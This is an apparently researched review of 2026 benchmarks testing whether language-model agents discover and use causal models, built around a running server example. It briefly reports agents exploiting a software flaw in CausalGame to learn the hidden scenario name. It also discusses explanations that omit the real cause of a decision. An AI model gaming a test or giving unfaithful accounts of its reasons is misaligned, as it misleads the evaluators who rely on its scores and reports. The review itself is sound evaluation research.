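GPT-5.5's 95% on CLadder is good evidence that it can answer short causal questions in a familiar format when the question supplies the causal model. Its results on invented and anti-commonsense stories make recall of facts an unlikely explanation. The score doesn't show how far this ability extends, and other tests from 2026 suggest that the ability is uneven. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the consequences of open-ended hypothetical changes. GPT-5.5 scored 65 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. On the counterfactual questions in *METER* (2026), people got 91% right and Qwen3-Next-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, got 73%.

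A high score also doesn't show that an agent knows when a causal conclusion is justified. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, CLadder supplies all the information needed for an answer. Engineers with a real log may not have that information. If the question about the server left out traffic and the graph, the right reply would be that the effect of the workers is not identifiable, but an agent used to questions with definite answers might say 0.50. A further difficulty with real datasets is that nobody may know the correct answer.

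Under the working definition, an agent holds a causal model only if changing a mechanism in the model changes the agent's answers and choices accordingly. Written questions can test part of this. After the agent answers 0.35, the tester could raise the probability of a slow response when traffic is high and the workers are on from 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent's answer should rise to 0.45. An agent that passes many such tests can use a causal model that somebody else has written down. To find out whether it can discover one, the tester has to withhold the probabilities and let the agent operate the switch.

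## Can agents find causes by running experiments?

The two servers have identical logs, but an agent that can operate the switch can find out which one it is running. It tosses a coin to decide whether the workers are on or off, then watches the traffic. If the workers attract visitors, traffic will be high 60 percentage points more often with the workers on than with them off.

The agent must also decide how many requests to spend on this. By a common rule, detecting a difference Δ between two settings takes about

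n = 16σ² / Δ²

measurements per setting, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. This gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of that size four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The 60-point gap in traffic takes about 7 requests per setting. The workers' 25-point effect on slow responses takes about 60, and a 5-point effect would take about 1,500.

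A hidden-world test measures how well an agent plans and interprets such experiments. An evaluator writes an SCM and hides it from the agent. The agent chooses observations and interventions, up to a fixed limit, and a simulator generates the results from the SCM. The agent then submits the causes it has found, and the evaluator checks them against the equations. The evaluator knows the right answers for certain, which is often not the case with real data, and can generate a new world for every test so that the agent can't answer from memory.

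### Separating direct causes from indirect ones

An experiment that changes one variable and leaves the rest alone measures that variable's total effect. Suppose traffic is steady and the workers affect responses only by shortening a queue. The queue is long 80% of the time when the workers are off and 30% when they are on. Responses are slow 70% of the time when the queue is long and 20% when it is short. An agent that switches only the workers on sees slow responses fall from 60% to 35%, as on the original server, and may wrongly conclude that the workers affect responses directly.

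A controlled experiment corrects this. The agent keeps the queue long while it switches the workers on and off. Responses are slow 70% of the time whether the workers are on or off, so the workers have no direct effect.

The same mistake can distort the size of an effect. In a linear model, a variable's total effect is the sum of the contributions from every directed path to the outcome, and each path contributes the product of its coefficients. Suppose each unit of traffic adds 3 milliseconds directly and also brings in 2 workers, each of which saves 1 millisecond. Changing traffic and letting the number of workers respond gives the total effect, 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 millisecond, while holding the workers fixed gives only the direct effect of 3 milliseconds.

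The agent only needs to hold mediators fixed, because random assignment balances everything else. If it doesn't know which variables are mediators, it can hold all the other variables fixed to be safe. It can also compare recorded requests that had the same queue length, as long as nothing unrecorded affects both the queue and the responses.

Changing many variables in one experiment can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them independently. If each can randomise only one, the number is N − 1. For 16 variables, that is 5 experiments instead of 15. The result assumes no hidden common causes, biased samples or feedback loops,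 and it counts experiments, not the measurements in each.

### A test that charges for evidence

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test of this kind. The agent has to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate the size of each effect. The equations are linear, with coefficients that vary somewhat between simulated individuals. All variables are visible, and their names are random strings.

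At each turn, the agent can observe a sample, run an experiment, check its budget or submit an answer. To run an experiment, it chooses which variables to set and two combinations of values for them, and the simulator randomly divides the sample between the two combinations. Experimental measurements use more of the budget than observations.

The researchers base the budget on what a competent strategy would cost:

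B_test = 10(p + 1) · c_o + min(2k, p) · (16σ² / δ²) · c_e

Here p is the number of candidate causes, k is the number of true direct causes, δ is the smallest effect the generator can produce, and c_o and c_e are the prices of one observed and one experimental individual. The first term is the cost of an initial look at all the variables, and the second is the cost of a controlled experiment on each of up to 2k candidates.

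By default, agents get a budget of five times B_test. A scripted procedure was tested that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment per candidate and applies a standard significance test. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials with the default budget, but in only 60 of 300 with B_test alone. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain an agent's failure at the default budget.

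The 3,802 episodes cover thirteen models and come from several separate studies. Each percentage below is the share of worlds in which an agent named exactly the right direct causes. Percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

| Study | Models | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 14 of 15 with controlled experiments, 9 of 15 with uncontrolled ones |
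| Budget 125 times larger | one model | up from 17% to 78% |
| Limit on the size of each purchase | one model | up from 21% to 64% |
| Same 15 worlds for everyone | six models | from 13% for the weakest to 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others |
| Harder worlds, 11 different ones per model | another panel | 91% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Written procedure | three models that otherwise ran no controlled experiments | 87%, 73% and 40% |
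| No procedure needed | three models that ran them unprompted | 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 60% and 53% for the others |

Liu and colleagues don't name the model in the budget and purchase-limit studies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only one they list for single-model work.

### Interpreting evidence and collecting it

In the first study, Sonnet received an observational sample and the results of one experiment on each candidate cause. Half the time, the experiments held the other candidates fixed. The rest of the time, they let the other candidates vary, so the results showed total effects. Sonnet could have obtained more evidence in both conditions, but it often failed to correct for the missing controls.

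The gap between 14 and 9 is only five worlds, so it could be chance. Even if Sonnet never did better with the uncontrolled evidence, the result would be like five coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens with probability 1/16.

Two other studies of Sonnet also suggest that it interprets evidence better than it collects it. In one, Sonnet was given the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, and it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 worlds. In the other, the average number of candidates it left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5 when the number of variables grew from 6 to 18, but among the candidates it did resolve, the share of true causes it found hardly changed (48% and 44%).

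Across 3,779 scored episodes from all the models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to steps before the final inference. An agent might never test a candidate, test it without holding the others fixed, or use too few measurements. Graph structure affects which error is common. Failing to hold the other candidates fixed caused 1% of errors in graphs without mediators and 44% in graphs with them.

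The scoring behind the 94.5% assigns each error to the first missing step, so an agent that never tested a candidate might also have misread the results if it had. The scoring also counts a candidate as "never tested" if the agent judged it from observations alone, though such an agent might have collected enough data and then made an error of inference by analysing it badly. The figure therefore shows that agents usually departed from the experimental procedure early, but not how well they would have done at the later steps.

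### Larger budgets, tools and rules

The agent ran no controlled experiments at the smaller budgets, and at the largest, which was 125 times the smallest, it ran one in only 15% of episodes. As the budget grew, the share of errors that came from never testing a candidate fell from 90% to zero, while the share that came from testing without controls rose from 6% to 81%. The 81% is a rough figure because there were only 16 errors to classify at the largest budget.

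With four basic statistical tools and the smallest budget, the agent did better than it had without tools at 125 times the budget. It again ran hardly any controlled experiments and relied on cheap observations. That method is sound in these worlds because they have no hidden variables, so a regression that includes the right variables gives the direct effect, just as the server's complete log gave the correct 35% and 60%. An agent can therefore reason well about causes and still score badly on the number of controlled experiments it runs.

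Tools for analysing causal structure made no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because the tools are for checking conclusions, and the agent had rarely reached one worth checking.

Limiting the size of each purchase raised the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 individuals per purchase, close to the 6.58 that an adequately powered experiment needed. With a tight limit, three differently worded prompts also led to the same results. The limit in effect set the sample size for the agent, which suggests that choosing one had been part of the agent's difficulty.

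Three other models went from running no controlled experiments to running between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode when given a written five-step procedure. Two of them were then more accurate than two of the models that experimented without being told to, so the habit of running controlled experiments isn't enough for high accuracy.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is the best evidence that a current language model can do the whole task unaided. However, all six percentages in the last two rows of the table are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each model was tested on only 15 worlds. A model with a true success rate of 82% would get all 15 right about one time in twenty. The comparison on harder worlds is even weaker evidence, because 91% and 36% are 10 and 4 out of 11, and the two models faced different worlds.

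### Comparison with simple procedures

The scripted procedure in *Causal Discovery Bench* shows what is achievable. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models directly with an older algorithm and with guessing. The agents must recover a whole causal graph of four to seven variables from 15 to 50 observations and a few experiments, each of which sets one variable.

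The algorithm, called PC, removes the link between any two variables that become independent when others are held fixed. It then uses colliders to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. For experiments, the researchers added a simple rule to set the variable with the most undirected links and see which of its neighbours change.

| Method | Submitted arrows that are correct | True arrows found | F1 |
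|---|---|---|---|
| PC with experiments | 67% | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Random graph | 35% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 19% | 23% |

The random graph does so well because the true graphs are dense. In the smallest worlds, five of the six pairs have an arrow, so a random arrow usually joins a pair that should have one, and it has an even chance of pointing the right way. Sparser graphs would lower the random score from 24% to 17%. Counting missing, extra and reversed arrows is more informative. PC made 4.8 such errors per graph, Sonnet 7.3, the random graph 8.2 and GPT-5.4 9.3.

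These worlds suit PC because the generator guarantees the assumptions PC relies on, such as no hidden variables and no near-cancellations. Sonnet still beat PC at the two difficulty levels that provide only 15 observations, too few for PC's independence tests to be reliable. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 are not the newest models, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

Access to experiments didn't help Sonnet, whose F1 was 36% when it could only observe and 32% when it could also intervene. Statistical tools lowered both models' scores, although similar tools had greatly improved results in Liu and colleagues' study. Deb and colleagues found that models with tools ran more tests and fewer experiments, and submitted fewer arrows. Their tools measured correlation and independence, which often leave an arrow's direction undetermined. The models also had far fewer observations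 than a large budget would allow.

### Right predictions with the wrong graph

Some tests require a prediction as well as a graph. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies imaginary crystals. It sees earlier measurements, adjusts the properties of one crystal, and must then predict the frequency of another that follows the same equations.

Unlike the do-operator, the adjustments shift a variable's baseline but leave its causes in place. Similarly, if an engineer added two workers to whatever number the scaling rule chose, traffic would still affect the number of workers.

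With observations alone, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted 92% of frequencies correctly in six-variable worlds, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also experiment, it got 80% of predictions right and its F1 rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct predictions aren't enough to show that an agent has found the mechanism.

That is right, but the low F1 doesn't show that the agent had no causal model. Predicting the frequency takes only one equation, with at most five weights and a constant, and in a world without noise, six suitable records can be enough to solve for them. The F1 score covers every arrow in the graph, including arrows between properties that don't matter for the prediction. An agent may therefore have a narrow causal model, with the right equation for the frequency but no idea what affects the temperature.

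An agent can also identify what affects an outcome without accurately predicting how large the effect is. When quadratic equations replaced the linear ones, GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting the frequency fell from 48% to 24%, although it identified the causal arrows about as well as before.

Many agents also stopped too early. Both successful and unsuccessful agents left about half their experiments unused, and the unsuccessful ones often submitted equations that contradicted their own data. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy in four-variable worlds from 48% to 60%. If the test used all 50 available graphs, that is an increase from 24 correct answers to 30, with one run per graph.

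Well-chosen experiments didn't guarantee a better graph. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the results of a sequence of experiments they had selected, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but it recovered fewer of the graph's arrows than when choosing its own.

### Records that mislead

None of the main tests so far includes biased records. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds them in a task where agents design drones. An agent divides protection among seven components, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and submits a final design, which the researchers score on a fleet of 1,000.

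The agent can inspect only the drones that return. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that attract enemies, so drones whose antennas break are more likely to survive. Most of the survivors therefore have damaged antennas, and an agent that sees the damage may decide to strengthen the antenna, which would lead to more losses. Inspecting only the survivors creates the same kind of false impression as studying only the server's slow responses.

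Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, achieved a survival rate of 68.0%. The theoretical best was 78–85%, depending on the scenario, and random designs achieved 52%. Extra reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored between 65% and 68% at every setting. Removing the selection bias from the records raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Some of the remaining shortfall may be due to chance. Splitting 200 drones into ten equal batches leaves 20 in each, and the measured survival rate of a design with a true rate of 70% will typically vary by about 10 percentage points between batches. By the rule for sample sizes, reliably telling a 68% design from a 78% one takes about 310 drones per design, more than the entire budget for both. Agents can do better by combining batches and examining the damage, but the theoretical best is what someone who already knows the equations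 could achieve. A scripted procedure with the same 200 drones would be a fairer standard.

Chen and colleagues also had language models grade the agents' reports, and only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on these scores. Still, among designs that had survived 75–85% of the time in exploration, those whose reports were credited with a correct causal explanation did 3 percentage points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse. Agents without an explanation may have chosen designs that had just been lucky in exploration.

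The test must also avoid leaking information about the hidden world. In early runs, agents found the scenario's name through a flaw in the game's software, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials. The researchers fixed the flaw before collecting their main results.

### Asking a model about experiments

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that training or prompting a language model to judge causal graphs can't work reliably, and that an agent can escape this limit by intervening. They treat a trained model as a function that scores answers by their similarity to examples. If two possible answers look almost the same to the network, their scores can differ by at most

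B · κ · √(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights, κ the size of the network's representations, and δ measures how different the two answers look. In larger graphs δ shrinks, so the right answer becomes harder to separate from a near miss.

The bound follows from simple geometry, but it applies only if training barely changes how the network represents its inputs, which is doubtful for large language models. The main example also fails, because it relies on the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ having opposite answers. The two have identical lists of correlations, and the answer in Corr2Cause, the test used in the example, depends only on that list, so the chain and the fork must have the same answer.

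Their proposed agent asks a language model questions such as "does V₂ change if we set V₁?" and uses the replies to update the probabilities of several candidate graphs. It doesn't intervene on anything either, so its questions produce no new data. For the two servers with identical logs, the language model would receive the same description and have to give the same answers, however many times we asked.

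Roy and Parbhoo's convergence theorem assumes that the replies are right more than half the time. Its guarantee can also be weak. With eight candidate graphs and a 10% error rate, the probability of reaching an answer after one question is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 20%.

The method raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on Corr2Cause from 34% to 93%. This is good evidence that breaking a hard question into small ones helps, as Sgouritsa and colleagues also found. But on larger graphs, the method's best accuracy was 83%, while always answering "no" would score 100% because every correct answer in that test is "no".

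### Causal reasoning, statistics or search

Small synthetic worlds are easier than real systems in some ways and harder in others. Most of these tests use linear equations, which suit standard regression, and none of the graphs contain feedback loops, so failing them is a bad sign. But meaningless names also prevent an agent from using background knowledge, and an engineer would work more slowly too if a server's data had columns named "qx7" and "lpr". As a compromise, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) keeps realistic names but assigns causal roles at random, and scores an agent's repairs separately from its causal account.

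The evaluator usually supplies the list of variables as well, so the test can't show whether an agent would notice that an important one, such as traffic, was missing. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) includes an enzyme test in which the agent must also work out which variables are relevant. This is closer to the real problem, although someone still chose the possible measurements.

An agent may use its experiments poorly for reasons other than weak causal reasoning. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best protein among 160,000, a task with no causal graph to discover. On a computer-generated set of proteins, three models used 75–94% of their measurements to retest proteins, compared with 24–38% for two scripted strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% this way and often relied on a single lucky reading. All five models chose worse proteins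 than the scripted strategies did. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, while a summary of past readings hardly affected it. The three models therefore seem to have run out of ideas for what to test next.

Agents can also fail to keep track of what happens in an experiment. *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed noise completely, yet GPT-4o recovered only 15% of ten-variable graphs, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered all of them. Many errors remained when models only had to track a given sequence of changes, without choosing experiments or proposing causes. The benchmark can't show whether an agent separates direct causes from indirect ones, because it accepts any graph in which each variable can reach the same others as in the true graph.

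Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked adults and language models to find which of four objects turned on a machine. When the machine needed two particular objects at once, 34 of the 51 adults who ran their own tests worked out both the objects and the rule. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 attempts, and DeepSeek's chat model in 1 of 24. When either object was enough, 48 of the 51 adults succeeded, as did GPT-5 in every attempt. So people also often fail to find a cause by experiment, and the strongest model did well when there were only four objects to test.

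Evaluators can separate some of these explanations by changing one part of the task at a time. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) compares the experiments that agents choose with randomly selected ones to test whether the agents' choices help. An evaluator can also give an agent's data to a standard statistical program. If the program finds the right causes and the agent did not, the agent collected enough evidence but misread it. Suppose an agent sets the server's workers by coin toss, measures ten requests at each setting, and reports that workers make no difference. It designed the right experiment, but with so few requests it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 25-point effect. The agent was wrong to treat this result as proof of no effect, and a larger sample would probably have corrected its conclusion.

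## Does an agent's causal explanation match what it does?

An agent that repairs a system usually also reports what was wrong with it. That causal account can differ from the beliefs that the agent's choices imply, and both can differ from the system's true structure. On the first server, where workers really do speed up responses, three agents could go wrong in different ways:

| The agent's account | The agent's choice | Mismatch |
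|---|---|---|
| Traffic drives the workers, and the workers speed up responses. | It switches the workers off. | The account is right, but the choice implies that workers do harm. |
| The workers attract traffic and make slow responses more common. | It keeps the workers on at any price below 25 percentage points. | The choices imply the right effect, but the account is wrong. |
| The workers attract traffic and make slow responses more common. | It switches the workers off. | The account and the choice agree, but both are wrong about the server. |

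A tester who checked only accounts would pass the first agent, and one who checked only choices would pass the second.

To infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, a tester has to know the agent's goals and offer it the right options. Halpern and Piermont infer beliefs from indifference. If an agent has turned the workers on and sees no benefit in also forcing a response to be fast, it presumably expects the workers to make that response fast. But an agent that doesn't care about the electricity bill would also see no benefit in forcing the bill down, whatever it believed about the workers' effect on it. Halpern and Piermont's theorem therefore gives a unique causal model only if the agent's preferences single out one value for each variable.

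Real agents also control few variables. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on people's causal beliefs, describes an agent that controls one variable and cares about one outcome. Even under strong assumptions, its choices reveal only which confounders it believes exist and the shortest paths it believes lead to the outcome from its action and from each confounder.

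### Repairing a system and explaining the fault

In ACED-REPAIR, the main part of the ACED benchmark, Chen and colleagues score an agent's repair separately from its causal explanation. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. It can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause, while others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The benchmark assigns these roles at random, so an agent can't use what it knows about greenhouses to work out which controls matter.

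Each experiment either records 400 units as they currently run or sets chosen controls on 400 new ones. The researchers score the recommended fix a by how much of the best possible improvement it achieves:

B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(nothing)) / (U(best) − U(nothing)))

U is the expected value of the true objective, which the agent never observes directly. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9.

In its causal account, the agent names a signal that marks the hidden cause, lists the decoys (signals that correlate with the output only through a confounder), and states whether each lever helps or harms. The account's score is an average:

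β = mean(marker, overlap with the true decoys, direction of each lever)

The overlap is the number of signals on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. An account passes if β is at least 0.8. The researchers accept an answer only if both parts pass.

In one greenhouse, plants get water about 12 times a day, and raising this to 25.6 increases the typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. If that is the best fix, a fix that raises the yield to 950 achieves 260 of the possible 350-gram gain, so it scores 0.74 and fails. The marker is dead leaf tissue, and the decoys are soil moisture and canopy temperature. With watering as the only lever, an agent that missed one decoy but got everything else right would score (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83 for its account and pass. An agent that named the wrong marker could score at most 0.67, so its account would fail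 even if it knew exactly what watering does.

The benchmark has nine causal structures. Here are three, with the share of worlds each model fixed:

| Structure | Difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the opposite way to the effect. | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one. | 78% | 72% | 72% |
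| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss. | 6% | 0% | 2% |

On the first server, confounding reverses the apparent effect, so helpful workers look harmful in the log. No model did well on the third structure. Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. An agent that finds only one of two equally important causes recovers about half the loss, far below the 90% it needs, and agents rarely recommended fixes for both.

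### Fixes without explanations

Across all nine structures, the leading models did as follows, averaged over three runs on 54 worlds:

| Model | Working fix | Working fix and correct account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4% on the combined score.

In the first run of all twelve models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. The two GPT-6 models correctly explained more than four-fifths of their working fixes, while Opus correctly explained fewer than half. The GPT-6 models lost most of their points before the explanation stage, when they were looking for a working fix. They tested a true lever in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of worlds but tried a complete working fix in only about half, usually because they lacked a second control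 or the right dose.

Some of these failures come from poor record-keeping. At each turn, the agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full history, Astra's combined score rose from 41% to 56%. Opus's fix rate rose from 39% to 52%, but its combined score rose only from 17% to 19%. Better memory therefore helped Opus repair systems without helping it explain them. Doubling Opus's experiments to 30 raised its combined score to 30%. These are single runs, and Sol's combined score varied between 22% and 43% with no change to the test.

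A simple script fixed 51% of worlds, nearly matching the best agent, Astra, which fixed 53%. The script measured the system once and ranked the controls by their correlation with the output. It then tested the top three in both directions and searched for the best dose of the best one or two. The script stored all its data, which the agents' notes did not, but it had no account of the mechanism worth scoring. Fixing half of these worlds therefore takes little causal knowledge beyond the rule that correlations need testing.

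### When the question is specified

In ACED-REPAIR, the agent has to work out what to ask, but in ACED-QUERY, the benchmark's other part, it is given a question about a specific relationship or decision and collects data to answer it. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of the simpler yes-or-no questions right with at least one version of the program that ran the models. On harder tasks, such as improving one outcome without harming another, the best models scored 90–94%.

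Success at answering questions didn't predict success at repairing systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions but almost never repaired a system. Astra, the best at repairs, scored 41% on those questions with the same program and 77% with a simpler one that also let it run code. Agents had only four turns per question, so some of Astra's errors may come from how it used them.

When Chen and colleagues removed the turn limit, agents in 35% of the failed attempts had collected strong evidence for the right answer but still answered wrongly, according to a language model's annotations.

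*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in invented organisms with 20 genes. In each organism, one gene or signal is stuck, and the agent must identify it before proposing a rescue. Claude Opus 4.6 rescued all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 11, and Sonnet 4.6 rescued all 20 but correctly diagnosed only 7. For these two models, a successful rescue was no evidence of a correct diagnosis, because they also rescued every organism they misdiagnosed.

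A rescue can work by compensating for a fault further up the causal chain. Similarly, an engineer could add workers to a server with a failing disk, then report that the server had too few workers. Responses would be fast again until the disk got worse.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. When experiments could distinguish the true fault from the alternatives, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. Seven models then received complete experimental records and two candidate causes. When the records included the result expected under each cause for every experiment, the models picked the right cause 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to 51–74%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

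This is good evidence that the models struggled to derive the consequences of a causal hypothesis. An agent can name a cause without being able to predict its effects, and then it can't use its own experiments to correct itself. All seven models were older than the leading ones in ACED, so the size of the problem may have changed.

### Beliefs, preferences and decisions in a grid world

A wrong action can come from a wrong belief, an unexpected goal, or a failure to act on a correct belief and goal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these causes in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a grid, and it saw the whole grid at every step.

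The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door with probes of its internal activity. They also asked the model about its surroundings in separate runs. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for values of the possible next states that make the observed choices most likely. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

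R = max over actions a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here a is the chosen action, g(a) is the value of the state it leads to, and E averages over the states the agent may be in, according to the probes. On the server, suppose an agent wants fast responses and knows that 65% of responses are fast with the workers on and 40% with them off. If it switches the workers off, the gap is 25 percentage points.

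The average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to act immediately to 0.27 after it reasoned. The probes identified the model's exact position less often after reasoning (13% of the time) than before (35%). The researchers conclude that reasoning helped the model act on its beliefs but did not improve its estimate of the state.

The gap is only as reliable as the estimated preferences, which were poor. They predicted 29% of new choices before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted preferences separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

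The researchers got more direct evidence by questioning the model. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Over a larger set of decisions, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of its six answers about walls, the key and the door changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

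But those six facts don't determine the best move. Two positions with the same walls around them can require different moves, so a model could represent all six facts without representing the route.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) turns this problem into a formal test. A set of factual questions is sufficient if, whenever situations share the same correct answers, at least one action is right in all of them. Suppose a tester asks the server agent only whether traffic is high and whether the workers are on. The two servers with identical logs can share both answers, but the right action is to keep the workers on in one and off in the other, so the two questions are not sufficient. An agent that answers them correctly and then acts wrongly may not know which server it has.

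The models tested were mainly fast ones that pick an option without writing any reasoning. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came after the system had answered every factual question correctly. When at least one answer was wrong, the action was still right 62–70% of the time. Even in situations where the questions covered enough to determine the right action, models that could read the facts from the history and could choose perfectly from a list of facts scored 20–45 points lower when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the models' own answers chose the right action 96–100% of the time.

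### Editing the stated reason

A tester can find out whether a stated reason affects an action by editing the reason and checking whether the action changes to match. Suppose the server agent writes, "Traffic drives the workers, so I should compare requests at equal traffic." The tester changes this to "The workers attract traffic, so I should compare all requests", deletes everything after it, and lets the agent continue. If the reason affects the action, the agent should now switch the workers off. Rewording the original sentence or changing an irrelevant detail should not change the action.

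Okcu and colleagues edited the model's reasoning in two ways. First, they paired the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, and gave the move it had originally made on that grid only 0.13–0.17. Second, they added one sentence recommending the model's second choice. When the model had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the recommended move. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

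Edits to the network's internal activity had much less effect. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at one layer over the last twelve tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. These edits may have targeted the wrong place, so the results don't show that the model doesn't use information stored in its internal activity.

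Because the added sentence named a move, the result shows that the model follows recommendations in its own reasoning, but not that it works out what a changed fact implies. The same problem arises in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which tested a navigation model. Injecting fixed reasoning lowered the model's navigation score from 72% to 12%. A second intervention had a similar effect, from which the paper concludes that the model wasn't just copying words such as "right". But that intervention also relied on direction words, so it doesn't fully exclude copying. The server edit above avoids this problem by changing a cause and leaving the agent to choose the action.

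Ignoring an edited reason can also be a good sign. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong reason before a model chose between two actions in household tasks. The original model followed the reason 82% of the time, and a specially trained version only 28%. The trained version's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to answer without reasoning, so it still used its own reasoning to some extent. It may have checked the inserted reason against the situation and rejected it. To test for this on the server, the tester could also edit the operators' manual to support the new reason.

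An agent can also use a reason even when no single edit changes its action. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a reasoning step as faithful only if altering it changes the final answer. Suppose a tester raises the server agent's figure for slow responses in high traffic with workers on from 0.6 to 0.8. The agent's prediction should rise to 45%, but it should still keep the workers on, because the prediction with them off is 60%. The step would count as unfaithful even though the agent used it correctly. The tester could detect the step's effect by asking for the highest price at which the agent would keep the workers on, which should fall from 25 points to 15.

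Edits can also come too late to change the move. In the grid world, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so much of the later text came after the model had in effect decided.

A tester can also edit the agent's input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests that add a biasing hint and compare the decisions and explanations with and without it. If the server agent switches the workers off after reading that its operator dislikes them, but gives only traffic as the reason, its explanation omits a cause of its behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose edits to the input that would change their answers, then checked whether the edits worked, and found that larger models succeeded more often.

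*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect. The third agent in the opening table would pass these edit tests because it switches the workers off for the reason it gives.

### Why a correct action is weak evidence

An agent that chooses at random between two options is right half the time, so one correct choice is weak evidence that its causal beliefs are true. Even repeated success may not show that they are, because an agent's own choices can prevent it from seeing evidence against them. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines a steady state as one in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only results that those beliefs can explain. In the paper's example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. Since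 they never skip the ritual, they never find out that the sun would rise without it.

A server agent could make the same mistake. If it believes that every response would be slow without the workers, it will keep them on, see the 35% slow responses it expects, and never learn that only 60% would be slow without them. Keeping them on is the best action, but the agent believes the workers reduce slow responses by 65 percentage points when they reduce them by only 25, so it could give up too much to keep them.

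Mistakes are easier to discover when they lead to bad actions. Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, many of the snakes escaped, and the governor could see from their growing number that the policy had failed.

### Why a wrong explanation may still come with a model

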